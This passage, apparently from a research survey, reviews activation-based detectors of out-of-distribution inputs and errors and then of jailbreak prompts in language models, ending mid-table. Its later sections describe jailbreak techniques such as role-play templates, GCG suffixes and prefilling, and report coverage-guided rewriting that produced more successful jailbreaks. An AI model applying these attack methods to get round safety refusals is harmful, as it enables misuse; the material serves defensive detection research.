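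*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the way many networks average each channel over all positions before computing the class scores. A channel with values of 0, 0, 0 and 4 and one with 1, 1, 1 and 1 both average 1, though the first has a much higher peak. DAVIS adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average, or uses the maximum instead, and passes the result to an existing detector.

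The best detector to pair it with depends on the network. On ResNet-50 it was SCALE, and the combination had an average far-OOD AUROC of 95.03%. SCALE alone scored 94.71% on ResNet-50 but 28.54% on Swin-B, a transformer. The best partner on Swin-B was the nearest-neighbour method, and that combination scored 91.59%. The main table from Hassan and colleagues reports the best combination for each network, so its results are somewhat better than an engineer who chose a combination in advance could expect.

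Knowing the architecture isn't enough to tell which detector will work. Hassan and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-B on the same five OOD datasets as the RAS paper, among others. Averaged over those five, their AUROCs are 80% for scaled ASH and 83% for SCALE, compared with 27% and 65% in the RAS paper. Different settings can't fully explain the gap, because the plain energy score has no settings and its AUROCs also differ, at 83% and 59%. The two teams probably used different trained weights or prepared the images differently.

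### Choosing settings without OOD examples

OpenOOD supplies OOD images for tuning, but an engineer usually doesn't know what abnormal inputs a system will receive. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different OOD datasets and found that the choice of dataset could change how the detectors ranked.

One proposal is to create OOD examples from the training data by removing some classes at random, retraining the network on the rest, and treating the removed classes as OOD. This is repeated with different classes, and the settings with the best average AUROC are then applied to the original network. The CIFAR-10 experiment removed between one and five classes, with ten random choices for each number, which required training 50 networks.

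Mondal and colleagues compared tuning on removed classes with tuning on images of random noise and on adversarial examples. The choice made little difference to detectors with one setting. The nearest-neighbour detector, whose only setting is the number of neighbours, scored almost the same on CIFAR-10 with all three. The choice mattered much more for PLF, which reshapes activations with a seven-setting function. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, PLF's AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.75% after tuning on noise, 76.61% after tuning on adversarial examples and 78.71% after tuning on removed classes. Removed classes gave PLF its best result in 22 of 27 tests, but adversarial examples often worked better for ASH.

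Mondal and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable to those from OpenOOD's own tuning images. But across five detectors and four datasets, switching to removed classes lowered far-OOD AUROC in 16 of 20 cases and raised near-OOD AUROC in 12. On ImageNet, PLF's AUROC fell from 95.27% to 91.90% on far-OOD images and rose from 76.82% to 78.08% on near-OOD ones. Removed classes come from the same collection of photographs, so they are near-OOD and contain no examples of a change in style. PLF's far-OOD loss of about three points is as large as many of the gaps between competing detectors. The 95.27% figure may also have been inflated because OpenOOD's tuning and test images for ImageNet share a source.

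The method has so far been tested only on convolutional networks, and retraining a large model dozens of times would take a lot of compute. Other researchers avoid this problem by using methods with fewer settings. RAS has none, and Hassan and colleagues chose DAVIS's only setting by adding random noise to ordinary images.

Yahiaoui and colleagues didn't use OpenOOD's tuning images either, arguing that BBAS's settings have little effect. This is true of the feature used for clustering, which changed AUROC by less than 1.5 points, but the choice of layers changed far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 6.5 points. They used two convolutional layers for the CIFAR datasets and one for ImageNet. They compared layers on the test datasets, so their choice wasn't independent of OOD examples, although they didn't simply pick the layers with the highest far-OOD score.

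### Changes of appearance

A photograph and a painting of a dog look different but belong to the same class. Researchers call this kind of change a covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces a class unfamiliar to the network. If the network still recognises the painted dog, flagging it is a false alarm. The standard benchmark scores don't count such false alarms because all their normal images come from the dataset the network was trained on.

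The *Ranked Activation Shift* paper also reports a "full-spectrum" test, which adds altered images of known classes to the normal data. On ImageNet-200, these images cut the AUROC of the energy score from 87.51% to 58.96% and that of RAS from 89.51% to 63.61%. ASH was the best of 23 detectors, with 67.18%. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, RAS scored 47.42%, slightly worse than chance. RAS dropped less on the full ImageNet, from 86.55% to 70.25%.

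These figures may overstate the false alarms that matter in practice, because the test counts altered images as normal even if the network misclassifies them.

Some researchers think a detector should flag changes of appearance. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count both kinds of shift as OOD because a change of style or image quality can also make a network's predictions unreliable. A detector that flags the painted dog is therefore correct by their definition.

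An engineer who wants the detector to accept such images can add them to the normal data used for tuning. *Activation Subspaces* did this with stylised pictures of ImageNet classes when tuning the decisive part of ActSub, to steer the detector towards differences in content. The paper's main tests use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the normal data, so they don't measure whether this reduced false alarms on stylised pictures.

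## Replications, simpler rivals and the cost of running a detector

Most results for activation-based detectors come from the people who devised them. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues independently checked surprise adequacy. They trained the same digit classifier 100 times on MNIST and measured how well LSA and DSA distinguished ordinary test digits from altered ones. Some digits were altered with the fast gradient sign method, which Kim and colleagues had used in the original 2018 study. Others had realistic damage, such as a change in contrast, which that study didn't cover.

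| Altered digits | DSA, average AUROC | LSA, average AUROC | LSA, worst and best copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign | 97.1% | 92.4% | 88.2% and 96.3% |
| Realistic damage | 83.5% | 77.9% | 75.8% and 79.5% |

The averages for the fast gradient sign method are close to the original ones, so the basic claim holds up on MNIST. But Weiss and colleagues used a different network and didn't rerun the other four attacks, the comparison of layers, or the tests on CIFAR-10, where DSA had done much worse.

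The 100 copies of the network shared an architecture and training data and differed only by chance events in training, such as the random starting weights. LSA's AUROC still varied by eight percentage points on the adversarial digits, while DSA's varied by about two. Many published gaps between detectors are smaller than eight points, so a result for LSA from a single network is little evidence of its rank. Weiss and colleagues recommend averaging over several trained networks. Averaging helps researchers, but an engineer who deploys one network has to test the detector on that network.

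Scott's rule, the original way of choosing LSA's bandwidth, worked well here. DSA was less sensitive than LSA to the amount of stored data. Keeping only a random third of the training traces lowered DSA's AUROC on adversarial digits by less than one point. Two other selection methods, leaving out surprising traces and leaving out near-duplicates, did no better than random selection.

Weiss and colleagues also rewrote the software without changing the scores. The original code ran each input through the network twice, once for the prediction and once for the activations. The new code gets both in one pass, compares many traces in a single array operation and spreads the work over several processor cores. On a desktop computer, it cut DSA's time to score 10,000 digits from 132 seconds to 4. It cut LSA's time from 10 seconds to 4 on a laptop, but made it no faster on the desktop. These times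 exclude one-off preparation. Much of the gain comes from scoring inputs in batches, which a monitor can't do if it must score each camera image as it arrives.

### Comparisons with output confidence

Software testers have often compared activation-based scores with the network's confidence to see which better identifies the inputs the network got wrong.

*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Papadakis and colleagues, 2019) used classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for clothing pictures, each over 92% accurate. The correlation between the highest softmax probability and a correct answer was 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on clothing. For LSA and DSA, the correlation stayed between −0.07 and 0.07. However, the paper's formula for LSA omits the original's logarithm and minus sign, and its formula for DSA measures the second distance from the new input. If the code followed these formulas, the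 study didn't test the original scores.

Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, found that softmax confidence and DSA on the last layer were almost equally good at ranking misclassified inputs first. They trained four classifiers on MNIST and tested them on digits from a related collection, EMNIST. They ranked the test digits by each score and measured how early the errors appeared. On this measure, a perfect order would score 100% and a random order would score between 51% and 58% on these networks. Softmax confidence and last-layer DSA both scored 88% to 95%.

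The switch from MNIST to EMNIST may have helped DSA. One network's accuracy fell from 98% on MNIST to 73% on EMNIST, so many of its errors were probably on unfamiliar handwriting, which DSA is meant to detect. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, used ordinary test images from the same source as the training data.

In 2022, Weiss and Tonella ran a much larger comparison, testing 39 ways of ranking inputs on 100 trained networks per dataset. They scored each ranking by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is about 50% for a random order and rises as errors appear earlier in the order. The columns marked "mixed" show results for ordinary and damaged inputs together.

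| Score | MNIST | MNIST, mixed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, mixed | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 98.22% | 88.09% | 70.81% | 68.79% | 73.52% |
| DSA | 92.48% | 69.73% | 61.17% | 57.93% | 66.20% |
| MDSA, per class | 89.86% | 68.64% | 56.13% | 52.98% | 65.78% |
| LSA, per class | 87.47% | 65.13% | 49.77% | 47.28% | 55.83% |
| Neuron coverage (*t* = 0.75) | 38.64% | 44.97% | 48.58% | 46.52% | 26.53% |

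Softmax confidence beat every form of surprise adequacy on every dataset. On MNIST, adding corrupted digits widened the lead of softmax confidence over distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA), so changing the data doesn't always favour DSA. Ranking inputs by neuron coverage was worse than ordering them randomly.

Weiss and Tonella tested an earlier claim for DeepGini, a score that equals 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. DeepGini did beat surprise adequacy and neuron coverage, but it was no better than using the highest class probability.

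Weiss and Tonella chose damaged inputs over adversarial ones because many attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The wrong class then wins only narrowly, and the low confidence makes the attack easy to detect. The DeepGini score reached an APFD above 98% in the earlier DeepGini study, which used adversarial digits, but 88% on damaged digits. A confidence score would do much worse against an attack that continues until the wrong class has a high probability. Weiss and Tonella warn against trusting their result in other applications.

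DSA did better at choosing data for retraining, where unfamiliar inputs are useful even if the network gets them right. Its results there didn't differ significantly from those of the confidence scores.

### From ranking inputs to raising alarms

Ranking inputs for labelling is easier than monitoring a system in use. A tester has the whole set of inputs, so they can rank them all and label from the top until the budget runs out. A monitor receives one input at a time and has to compare its score with a threshold fixed in advance. If new lighting raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the monitor may flag every input.

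Some ranking methods can't run in a monitor. One of them needs other inputs from the same test set, because it averages the network's prediction for each input with its predictions for similar ones.

The quality of a ranking does carry over if a method scores each input separately, as softmax confidence and surprise adequacy do. APFD then depends only on AUROC and the network's error rate, *e*:

APFD = 1 − *e*/2 − (1 − *e*) × (1 − AUROC)

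Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about 31% of ordinary test images. At that error rate, their APFDs correspond to AUROCs for detecting errors of about 80% for softmax confidence, 66% for DSA and 50% for LSA, which makes LSA no better than guessing on this task.

Neither kind of score is the best available. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSel*, studied networks trained on ordinary images and then trained further on damaged ones. Their method, MetaSel, trains a separate model to predict errors from the network's outputs before and after the further training, because an answer that changed is more likely to be wrong. They compared it with ten other methods, with each selecting between 1% and 10% of the test images.

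MetaSel came first or tied for first in all 92 comparisons. LSA, DSA and MDSA never came second, and simple confidence scores came second only six times. The most frequent runner-up, with 43 second places, trains five additional networks. The next most frequent, with 27, finds the training images with the most similar activations and checks whether their true labels match the network's prediction. So activations can help predict errors, but the labels of the neighbouring images seem to matter more than the distance to them.

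MetaSel needs an earlier version of the network. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues justify its longer running time by noting that testers select inputs only occasionally and don't need the result in real time. This justification doesn't apply to a run-time monitor, which has to check inputs as they arrive.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Surprise adequacy is a poor predictor of errors, partly because many errors occur on familiar inputs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two warning signs in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*. An input is ambiguous if it fits another class almost as well as the predicted one, and atypical if it fits the predicted class badly.

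They measure both from the density of training traces around the input, estimated separately for each class. Suppose a network labels two pictures "cat". The first lies where the density of cats is 2 and that of dogs is 1.9. If the classes are equally common, the chance that it shows a dog is 1.9/3.9, or 49%, even though it looks like a normal cat. The second lies where the density of cats is 0.001 and that of dogs is 0.000001. It is a thousand times more likely to be a cat than a dog, but hardly any training image resembles it, so LSA would flag only this picture.

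Li and colleagues combine the two signs in one score. It ranked errors better than 23 other methods in 14 of 18 tests on images and text, and came second in the other four. Activations can therefore predict errors better than output confidence if the score also compares classes.

SelfChecker, a monitor from 2021, estimates which class each layer's activations fit best and raises an alarm if most of the chosen layers disagree with the network's final answer. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues reran it along with DeepInfer and Prophecy, two other tools that predict errors. DeepInfer works backwards through the network to derive conditions that an input should meet. Prophecy learns rules about neuron values from the network's right and wrong answers.

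SelfChecker's published results held up on the one network supplied with its code, a CIFAR-10 classifier. It flagged 1,251 of the network's 1,955 errors (64%) and 239 of its 8,045 correct answers (3%). DeepInfer's results held up for only 8 of 29 networks. Its scripts contained hard-coded values, and different networks used different scripts for the same job. Pinconschi and colleagues had to modify both tools because DeepInfer couldn't process images and SelfChecker crashed on tabular data, where its density estimate failed, as LSA's sometimes does.

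They conclude that DeepInfer performed best on average, but the published counts don't support this. DeepInfer's counts for CIFAR-10 imply that the network made 4,401 errors, but it made 1,955. Many of the counts for tabular data have similar mismatches, including some of SelfChecker's. Prophecy caught only 5% of errors on CIFAR-10 because its training data contained few wrong answers. When trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it caught 74% of errors but also flagged 18% of correct answers.

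According to Pinconschi and colleagues, monitors of this kind are suited mainly to inputs that resemble the training data, but an OOD detector is meant to catch inputs that differ from it.

Ma and colleagues altered 100 images from each dataset step by step until the network changed its answer, and kept the last two versions of each image. The two versions were almost identical, but the network classified one correctly and the other incorrectly. None of the scores, including those based on confidence, reliably separated the correctly classified versions from the misclassified ones.

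Even a wrong answer may do no harm. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta and colleagues trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. They counted the system as safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps.

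Lin and colleagues used kernel density estimation, the technique behind LSA, to measure how familiar the movements of the cart and pole were. Under many of the new settings, familiarity dropped sharply but the pole stayed up, so an alarm for unfamiliar movements would have interrupted a working system.

One approach is to predict where the system is heading and raise an alarm if it might break a safety rule. In tests on simulated cars, the monitor looked five time steps ahead for collisions. It widens its margin of error when its recent predictions have been poor, so it doesn't have to assume that conditions match those in training. But it assumes perfect knowledge of the positions of the car and every obstacle, which in many vehicles comes from the camera network that needs monitoring.

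### Storage and computing time

Some methods store thousands of times more data than others. The table compares their storage for 60,000 training images in ten equal classes and a layer of 1,600 neurons, the size Weiss and Tonella used for MNIST. It assumes four bytes per number.

| Method | What it stores | Size | Work for each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | Nothing | 0 | Find the highest of ten probabilities |
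| Bounding boxes, one per class | Two limits per neuron and class | 0.13 MB | Up to 3,200 comparisons |
| NAC with 50 bins | One histogram per neuron | 0.32 MB | Compute gradients, then look up 1,600 bins |
| On-off patterns in a plain table | One bit per neuron and image | 12 MB | Compare with 6,000 patterns |
| MDSA, per class | An average and a covariance matrix per class | 102 MB | About 2.6 million multiplications |
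| LSA or DSA | Every training trace | 384 MB | Compare with 6,000 traces, or 9.6 million pairs of numbers |

The entry for DSA assumes that its second distance, between two stored traces, is computed in advance. Otherwise, DSA also has to search the 54,000 traces of the other classes.

MDSA loses its storage advantage when there are many classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 neurons, so storing every trace takes about 10.5 GB. A separate covariance matrix for each of the 1,000 classes would take 16.8 GB, and the roughly 1,280 images per class would be too few to determine each matrix. A single matrix shared by all classes takes only 17 MB. Storing every trace is harder still for language models, which have much larger training sets.

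Faster scoring can also require more memory. Weiss and Tonella calculate that scoring MNIST images with DSA in eight parallel batches of 32 could briefly need more than 98 GB.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues timed the scores on two networks, using the faster code from 2021. The times below cover ranking a whole test set, including running the network.

| Score | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet152, CIFAR-100 |
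| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 2.0 s | 25.6 s |
| MDSA | 3.0 s | 48.3 s |
| LSA | 9.2 s | 63.3 s |
| DSA | 167.4 s | 228.4 s |
| MetaSel | 51.0 s | 278.0 s |

With 10,000 test images, DSA takes about 17 milliseconds per image on the smaller network, and MDSA takes 0.3. Either could keep up with a camera that takes ten images per second, at least on a server with a powerful graphics processor. SelfChecker might not keep up, since it took about 135 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in tests by Pinconschi and colleagues. It also needed 32 minutes of preparation, which used up to 43 GB of memory.

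### False alarms when attacks are rare

For many systems, the greatest burden of running a detector is dealing with false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of the adversarial inputs and flags 5% of the ordinary ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, and misses five attacks. About one alarm in 527 is genuine. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 835 hours.

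The same detector looks very different when abnormal inputs are common.

| Abnormal inputs per million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |
| 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |

Many published tests resemble the last row, with equal numbers of normal and abnormal inputs. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in all four rows.

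Errors are usually far more common than attacks, so they are a more practical target for a detector. In the SelfChecker test, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 20% of images, and 84% of the alarms were genuine. If the network misclassified only 1% of images and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 18% of the alarms would be genuine.

A team that can check only 1,000 inputs a day could review the 1,000 highest scores instead of using a threshold. The detector would then only need to rank inputs, but the team would miss any attack ranked below the top 0.1%. An average over the whole ranking doesn't show whether attacks rank that high.

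In the first row, a detector that catches 95% of attacks must flag no more than about one ordinary input in 10,500 for half its alarms to be genuine. The usual test sets are too small to confirm such a low rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 10,000 ordinary images, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%. At a million inputs a day, that rate would produce 300 false alarms alongside 95 genuine ones.

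## Tests on language models and jailbreak prompts

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model answer anyway, for example by presenting the request as part of a role-play. If jailbreaks put the model into unusual internal states, a monitor could flag them before the model writes its first word.

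### Neurons, tokens and training data

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which passes information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the outputs of both layers as neurons. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) also include some intermediate values from inside each layer, but not the numbers that the attention layer uses to determine which tokens are relevant to each other.

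Every neuron has a separate activation for each token in a prompt. Zhou and colleagues use only the activations at the last token. In chat models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. Ren and colleagues average over all the tokens, much as some studies of image classifiers average over positions. Both methods can miss a brief signal in the middle of a prompt, which may fade before the last token or disappear in the average.

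The training distribution is also hard to define. Meta trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 2 trillion tokens, far more than anyone testing it could run through the model again. Web text may well include posted jailbreak prompts, so a jailbreak isn't clearly outside the training data. A chat model has no small set of classes, so a monitor can't compare a prompt with the training examples of its predicted class, as surprise adequacy usually does.

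Zhou and colleagues ruled out surprise adequacy and the range-based counts (k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage) because both need activations from the training data. Storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes, or 650 megabytes per query. They estimated that these queries were equivalent to 0.0002% of the training data, so storing the states for all of it would take about 2.6 million terabytes. Range-based counts avoid that storage by keeping a running minimum and maximum, but they still require running the model on all the training data.

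### Coverage on normal prompts and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues tested OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, which range in size from 125 million to 27 billion parameters. OPT and Pythia have no safety training. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

The starting test set had 1,500 ordinary queries from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of everyday instructions. The researchers then added 500 prompts of one of three kinds, or replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with them. The first kind consisted of paraphrases of ordinary queries, such as "Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?" The second consisted of plainly harmful requests, which a safety-trained model should refuse. The third consisted of jailbreaks made by putting such requests into attack templates.

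The table shows the average change in neuron coverage across the four models, as a percentage of the starting coverage. In Llama-2's attention layers, for example, jailbreaks raised coverage by 18.87%, from 0.51 to about 0.61.

| Change to the 1,500 ordinary queries | Attention layers | MLP layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add 500 paraphrases | +3.16% | +0.93% |
| Add 500 harmful requests | +6.23% | +2.40% |
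| Add 500 jailbreaks | +15.23% | +2.96% |
| Replace 500 with paraphrases | −4.04% | −3.57% |
| Replace 500 with harmful requests | −0.10% | −1.24% |
| Replace 500 with jailbreaks | +10.67% | −0.49% |

In the attention layers, jailbreaks raised coverage even when the test set stayed the same size, so a larger test set alone can't explain the increase. In the MLP layers, replacing ordinary queries with jailbreaks slightly lowered coverage on average, partly because some of these layers, such as Pythia's at 0.93, already had little room for an increase. But coverage in Gemma's MLP layers started at 0.52, and adding jailbreaks raised it by only 1.54%.

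Zhou and colleagues also tried four other measures and concluded that all five could recognise attacks. That conclusion is doubtful for top-k neuron patterns, which measures how many different combinations of most-active neurons appear. In the attention layers, the count rose by 32.99% with jailbreaks and 33.02% with paraphrases. Nearly every query produced its own combination, so adding 500 prompts of any kind to 1,500 raised the count by about a third. Neural Coverage (NLC), which is based on covariance, rose by 44.03% with jailbreaks and only 2.77% with paraphrases, but the increase with jailbreaks ranged from 5% on Llama-2 to 109% on OPT. Neuron coverage was more consistent across models.

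The researchers then had the models generate ten tokens and measured coverage after each one. In the three larger models, the coverage gap between jailbreaks and paraphrases narrowed as the answer got longer. This is useful for monitoring because the best time to check is before the answer starts.

### A detector built on neuron counts

Zhou and colleagues used these results to build a detector for single prompts. It counts the active neurons in each block's attention layer at the last token of the prompt, without recording which neurons they are. OPT-125M has 12 blocks, so each prompt becomes a list of 12 numbers. A small neural network then classifies the list as normal or jailbreak.

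They trained it on 2,500 ordinary queries from Alpaca-GPT4 and 2,500 jailbreaks from JailBreakV, the source of the jailbreaks in the coverage test. They then tested it on other prompts from both sources and on four sets that it hadn't trained on:

- TruthfulQA, a set of 817 ordinary questions
- 200 prompts from GCG, an attack that searches for a string of odd-looking text to put after a harmful request
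- 50 prompts based on DeepInception, an attack that hides the request in nested fictional scenes
- 200 prompts from Masterkey, which generates jailbreaks automatically.

The table shows the share of prompts that the detector classified correctly. The researchers didn't test it on Gemma.

| Test prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, Alpaca-GPT4 | 97.00% | 95.60% | 94.60% |
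| Ordinary, TruthfulQA | 95.47% | 91.43% | 82.13% |
| Jailbreaks, JailBreakV | 91.40% | 97.00% | 99.40% |
| Jailbreaks, GCG | 88.50% | 86.00% | 77.00% |
| Jailbreaks, DeepInception | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Jailbreaks, Masterkey | 99.00% | 93.50% | 97.00% |
| *Average* | 95.23% | 93.92% | 91.69% |

The overall average is 93.61%. It weights the six sets equally, and four of them contain only jailbreaks, so false alarms have a limited effect on it. False alarms were more common on the unfamiliar questions. On Pythia, the detector flagged 5% of the Alpaca-GPT4 queries but 18% of the TruthfulQA questions.

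The baselines did much worse. A perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, averaged 48% on Llama-2. It caught most GCG prompts, which end in strange text, but none from DeepInception or Masterkey, which read like normal text. PARDEN, which relies on the model to recognise harmful content, averaged about 67%. Self-Reminder scored 74% on the jailbreak sets alone.

The comparison favours the new detector, because it was trained on thousands of jailbreaks and these three methods were not. A classifier trained on the text of the same prompts would have been a more informative baseline. Without one, it isn't clear that using activations improves detection over using the text alone.

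In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues scored each prompt by how much it added to the coverage of the 1,500 ordinary queries. They set the threshold at the average score for paraphrases of those queries. On Llama-2, 97.8% of jailbreaks scored above the threshold and 83.4% of paraphrases scored below it. But paraphrases are easy to recognize as normal, because the starting set already contains queries with the same meaning. The test included no new ordinary questions, which would probably add more coverage than paraphrases do.

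### Attacks or templates?

The normal prompts came from Alpaca-GPT4, which consists of everyday instructions, while the jailbreaks came from JailBreakV, where many prompts are harmful requests inside elaborate templates. A detector could therefore tell them apart by topic, length or phrasing without detecting anything specific to a successful attack.

Templates appear to account for more than half of the increase in attention-layer coverage from jailbreak prompts. The harmful requests and the jailbreaks both came from JailBreakV, where the jailbreaks consist of the requests with templates added. The requests alone raised coverage by 6.23%, compared with 15.23% for the jailbreaks.

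The effect also appeared in models without safety training. Adding jailbreaks raised coverage by 24.07% in Pythia's attention layers, more than in either safety-trained model. Zhou and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks get around "safety neurons" in safety-trained models, but Pythia was never trained to refuse. For models like Pythia, they suggest instead that harmful topics activate different neurons, and that jailbreaks raise coverage more than plain harmful requests partly because of their unusual templates.

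A detector that learns from two datasets can fail badly. One baseline classified prompts by whether their internal states were closer to those of the ordinary training queries or the training jailbreaks. It wrongly flagged all 817 TruthfulQA questions on Llama-2 and missed all 200 GCG jailbreak prompts on Pythia.

The main detector's results on GCG are the best evidence that it learned more than the training templates. GCG prompts have no role-play template, and the training data excluded them, yet the detector caught 77% to 89% of them. However, GCG prompts contain a string of odd text right before the point where the detector reads the activations, so it may have caught them because that text is unusual.

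Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found a similar separation in eight models, including three without instruction training and one whose safety training had been undone. They compressed each prompt's internal states into 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them, which distinguished jailbreaks from benign prompts well in every model, even in early layers. They interpret this as a sign that the models encode adversarial intent early in processing the prompt. Another explanation is that early layers reflect the wording of jailbreaks, which often tell the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules.

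Their test can't separate the two explanations. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection of prompts that people had shared online, and neither set included optimised attacks such as GCG. The researchers also tried skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal while the model was running. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact, though they counted garbled output as a successful defence.

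A direct test would put harmless requests into jailbreak templates. If the detector flagged a request for a cake recipe inside a role-play template, it would be responding to the template. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test. A template detector could still be useful, since many people reuse published jailbreaks, but it would raise false alarms on harmless role-play and might miss a jailbreak written in plain language.

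### Coverage under small changes to a text

Ren and colleagues controlled for some of these differences. They tested models such as BERT, T5 and Llama-2 on tasks like classifying news and film reviews. The attacks altered letters or words until the model's answer changed, for example by misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne". The control texts had similar alterations that left the answer the same. Both sets of texts came from the same 5,000 originals, so they differed mainly in whether the model got them wrong.

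The table shows how much each set raised coverage in decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2.

| Measure | Harmless changes | Adversarial changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage (*t* = 0.75) | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage (*k* = 100) | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |

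Across all models and measures, the adversarial texts increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones did (the paper gives both 0.28% and 0.32%). Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they are far too small to be useful for detection. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, and that the errors added little.

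An activation "outside the training range" also means little when the range comes from a sample. Suppose testers set the ranges with 5,000 texts and then run 5,000 new ones of the same kind. Each neuron's highest activation is equally likely to come from either group, so the new texts should exceed the old maximum in about half of the neurons. With 10,000 new texts, the expected share is two thirds. In the study's classification tests, strong activation coverage was 45% to 50% for the 5,000 original texts and 62% to 70% after adding 5,000 adversarial ones. Both results are close to what chance would produce if the ranges came from about 5,000 texts. Ren and colleagues say it remains an open question how much baseline data to use, and which data.

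Coverage was better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, it correctly ranked a varied test set above two sets made of slightly altered copies of a few texts. This fits the results on jailbreaks, which differ from everyday queries far more than a misspelled review differs from the original. But the study itself didn't test jailbreaks, and it leaves prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the model's input, to future work.

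Coverage also helped create attacks. Ren and colleagues altered texts at random and kept building on those that raised any of three coverage measures. About 20% of the resulting texts fooled the model, compared with 16% without coverage guidance. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite jailbreaks for five rounds. Choosing the rewrites that raised coverage most produced 32 successful jailbreaks by the last round, while choosing at random produced 12. That experiment used one model and started from only five prompts.

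### Reading the hidden states directly

Newer detectors use the activations themselves, often called hidden states, instead of counting active neurons. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*. Their AbnorDetector selects the layers that differ most between normal and abnormal prompts. The "Lite" version counts the active neurons in those layers, while the "Full" version passes all the layers' activations to a classifier. Both versions use activations from only the last token of the input.

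On prompts from the same sources as the training data, the Lite version averaged 95% to 99% accuracy on four models, and the Full version did slightly better. The gap was sometimes much larger on unfamiliar jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-70B, Lite caught 71% of the prompts from the WildJailbreak set, and Full caught 100%. So counts can discard information needed to detect new attacks. All the normal prompts again came from Alpaca-GPT4, and the reported tests on unfamiliar data seem to contain only jailbreaks, so they don't show how often the detector would flag new kinds of normal prompts.

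The choice of layer isn't settled either. On Llama-2, the Lite version was right 99.07% of the time using only MLP layers and 96.33% using only attention layers, though the coverage study would suggest that attention layers work better.

Zhou and colleagues also trained AbnorDetector to recognise false answers. On TruthfulQA, the Lite version did little better than chance, and the Full version averaged 68%. Both did much better on datasets that supplied background facts along with the question, probably because false answers contradicted those facts. With a quarter of the layers selected, the detector added only about 5% to the processing time of the smaller models and 1.3% to that of the 70-billion-parameter model.

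In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept their detector, SALO, from learning jailbreak templates by training it on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts that included no jailbreaks. They then set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to reveal when models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

To choose which layers and tokens to examine, researchers copied activations from a harmful prompt ("How to make a bomb?") into the model's processing of a harmless one ("How to make a cake?") and checked whether the model then refused. The copied activations caused refusals most reliably when they came from the middle layers, just after the harmful word. The effect was weaker at the last token. Since later tokens can't change the activations of earlier ones, an attacker who adds text after a request can't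 erase the signal the request produced.

SALO therefore scans the middle layers at every token and keeps the strongest responses. The next table compares the share of harmful prompts it caught with the share caught by a linear probe, a simpler detector that uses a weighted sum of activations. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with agreement, and AutoDAN writes jailbreaks in fluent language.

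| Harmful prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | Mistral-7B, probe | Mistral-7B, SALO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
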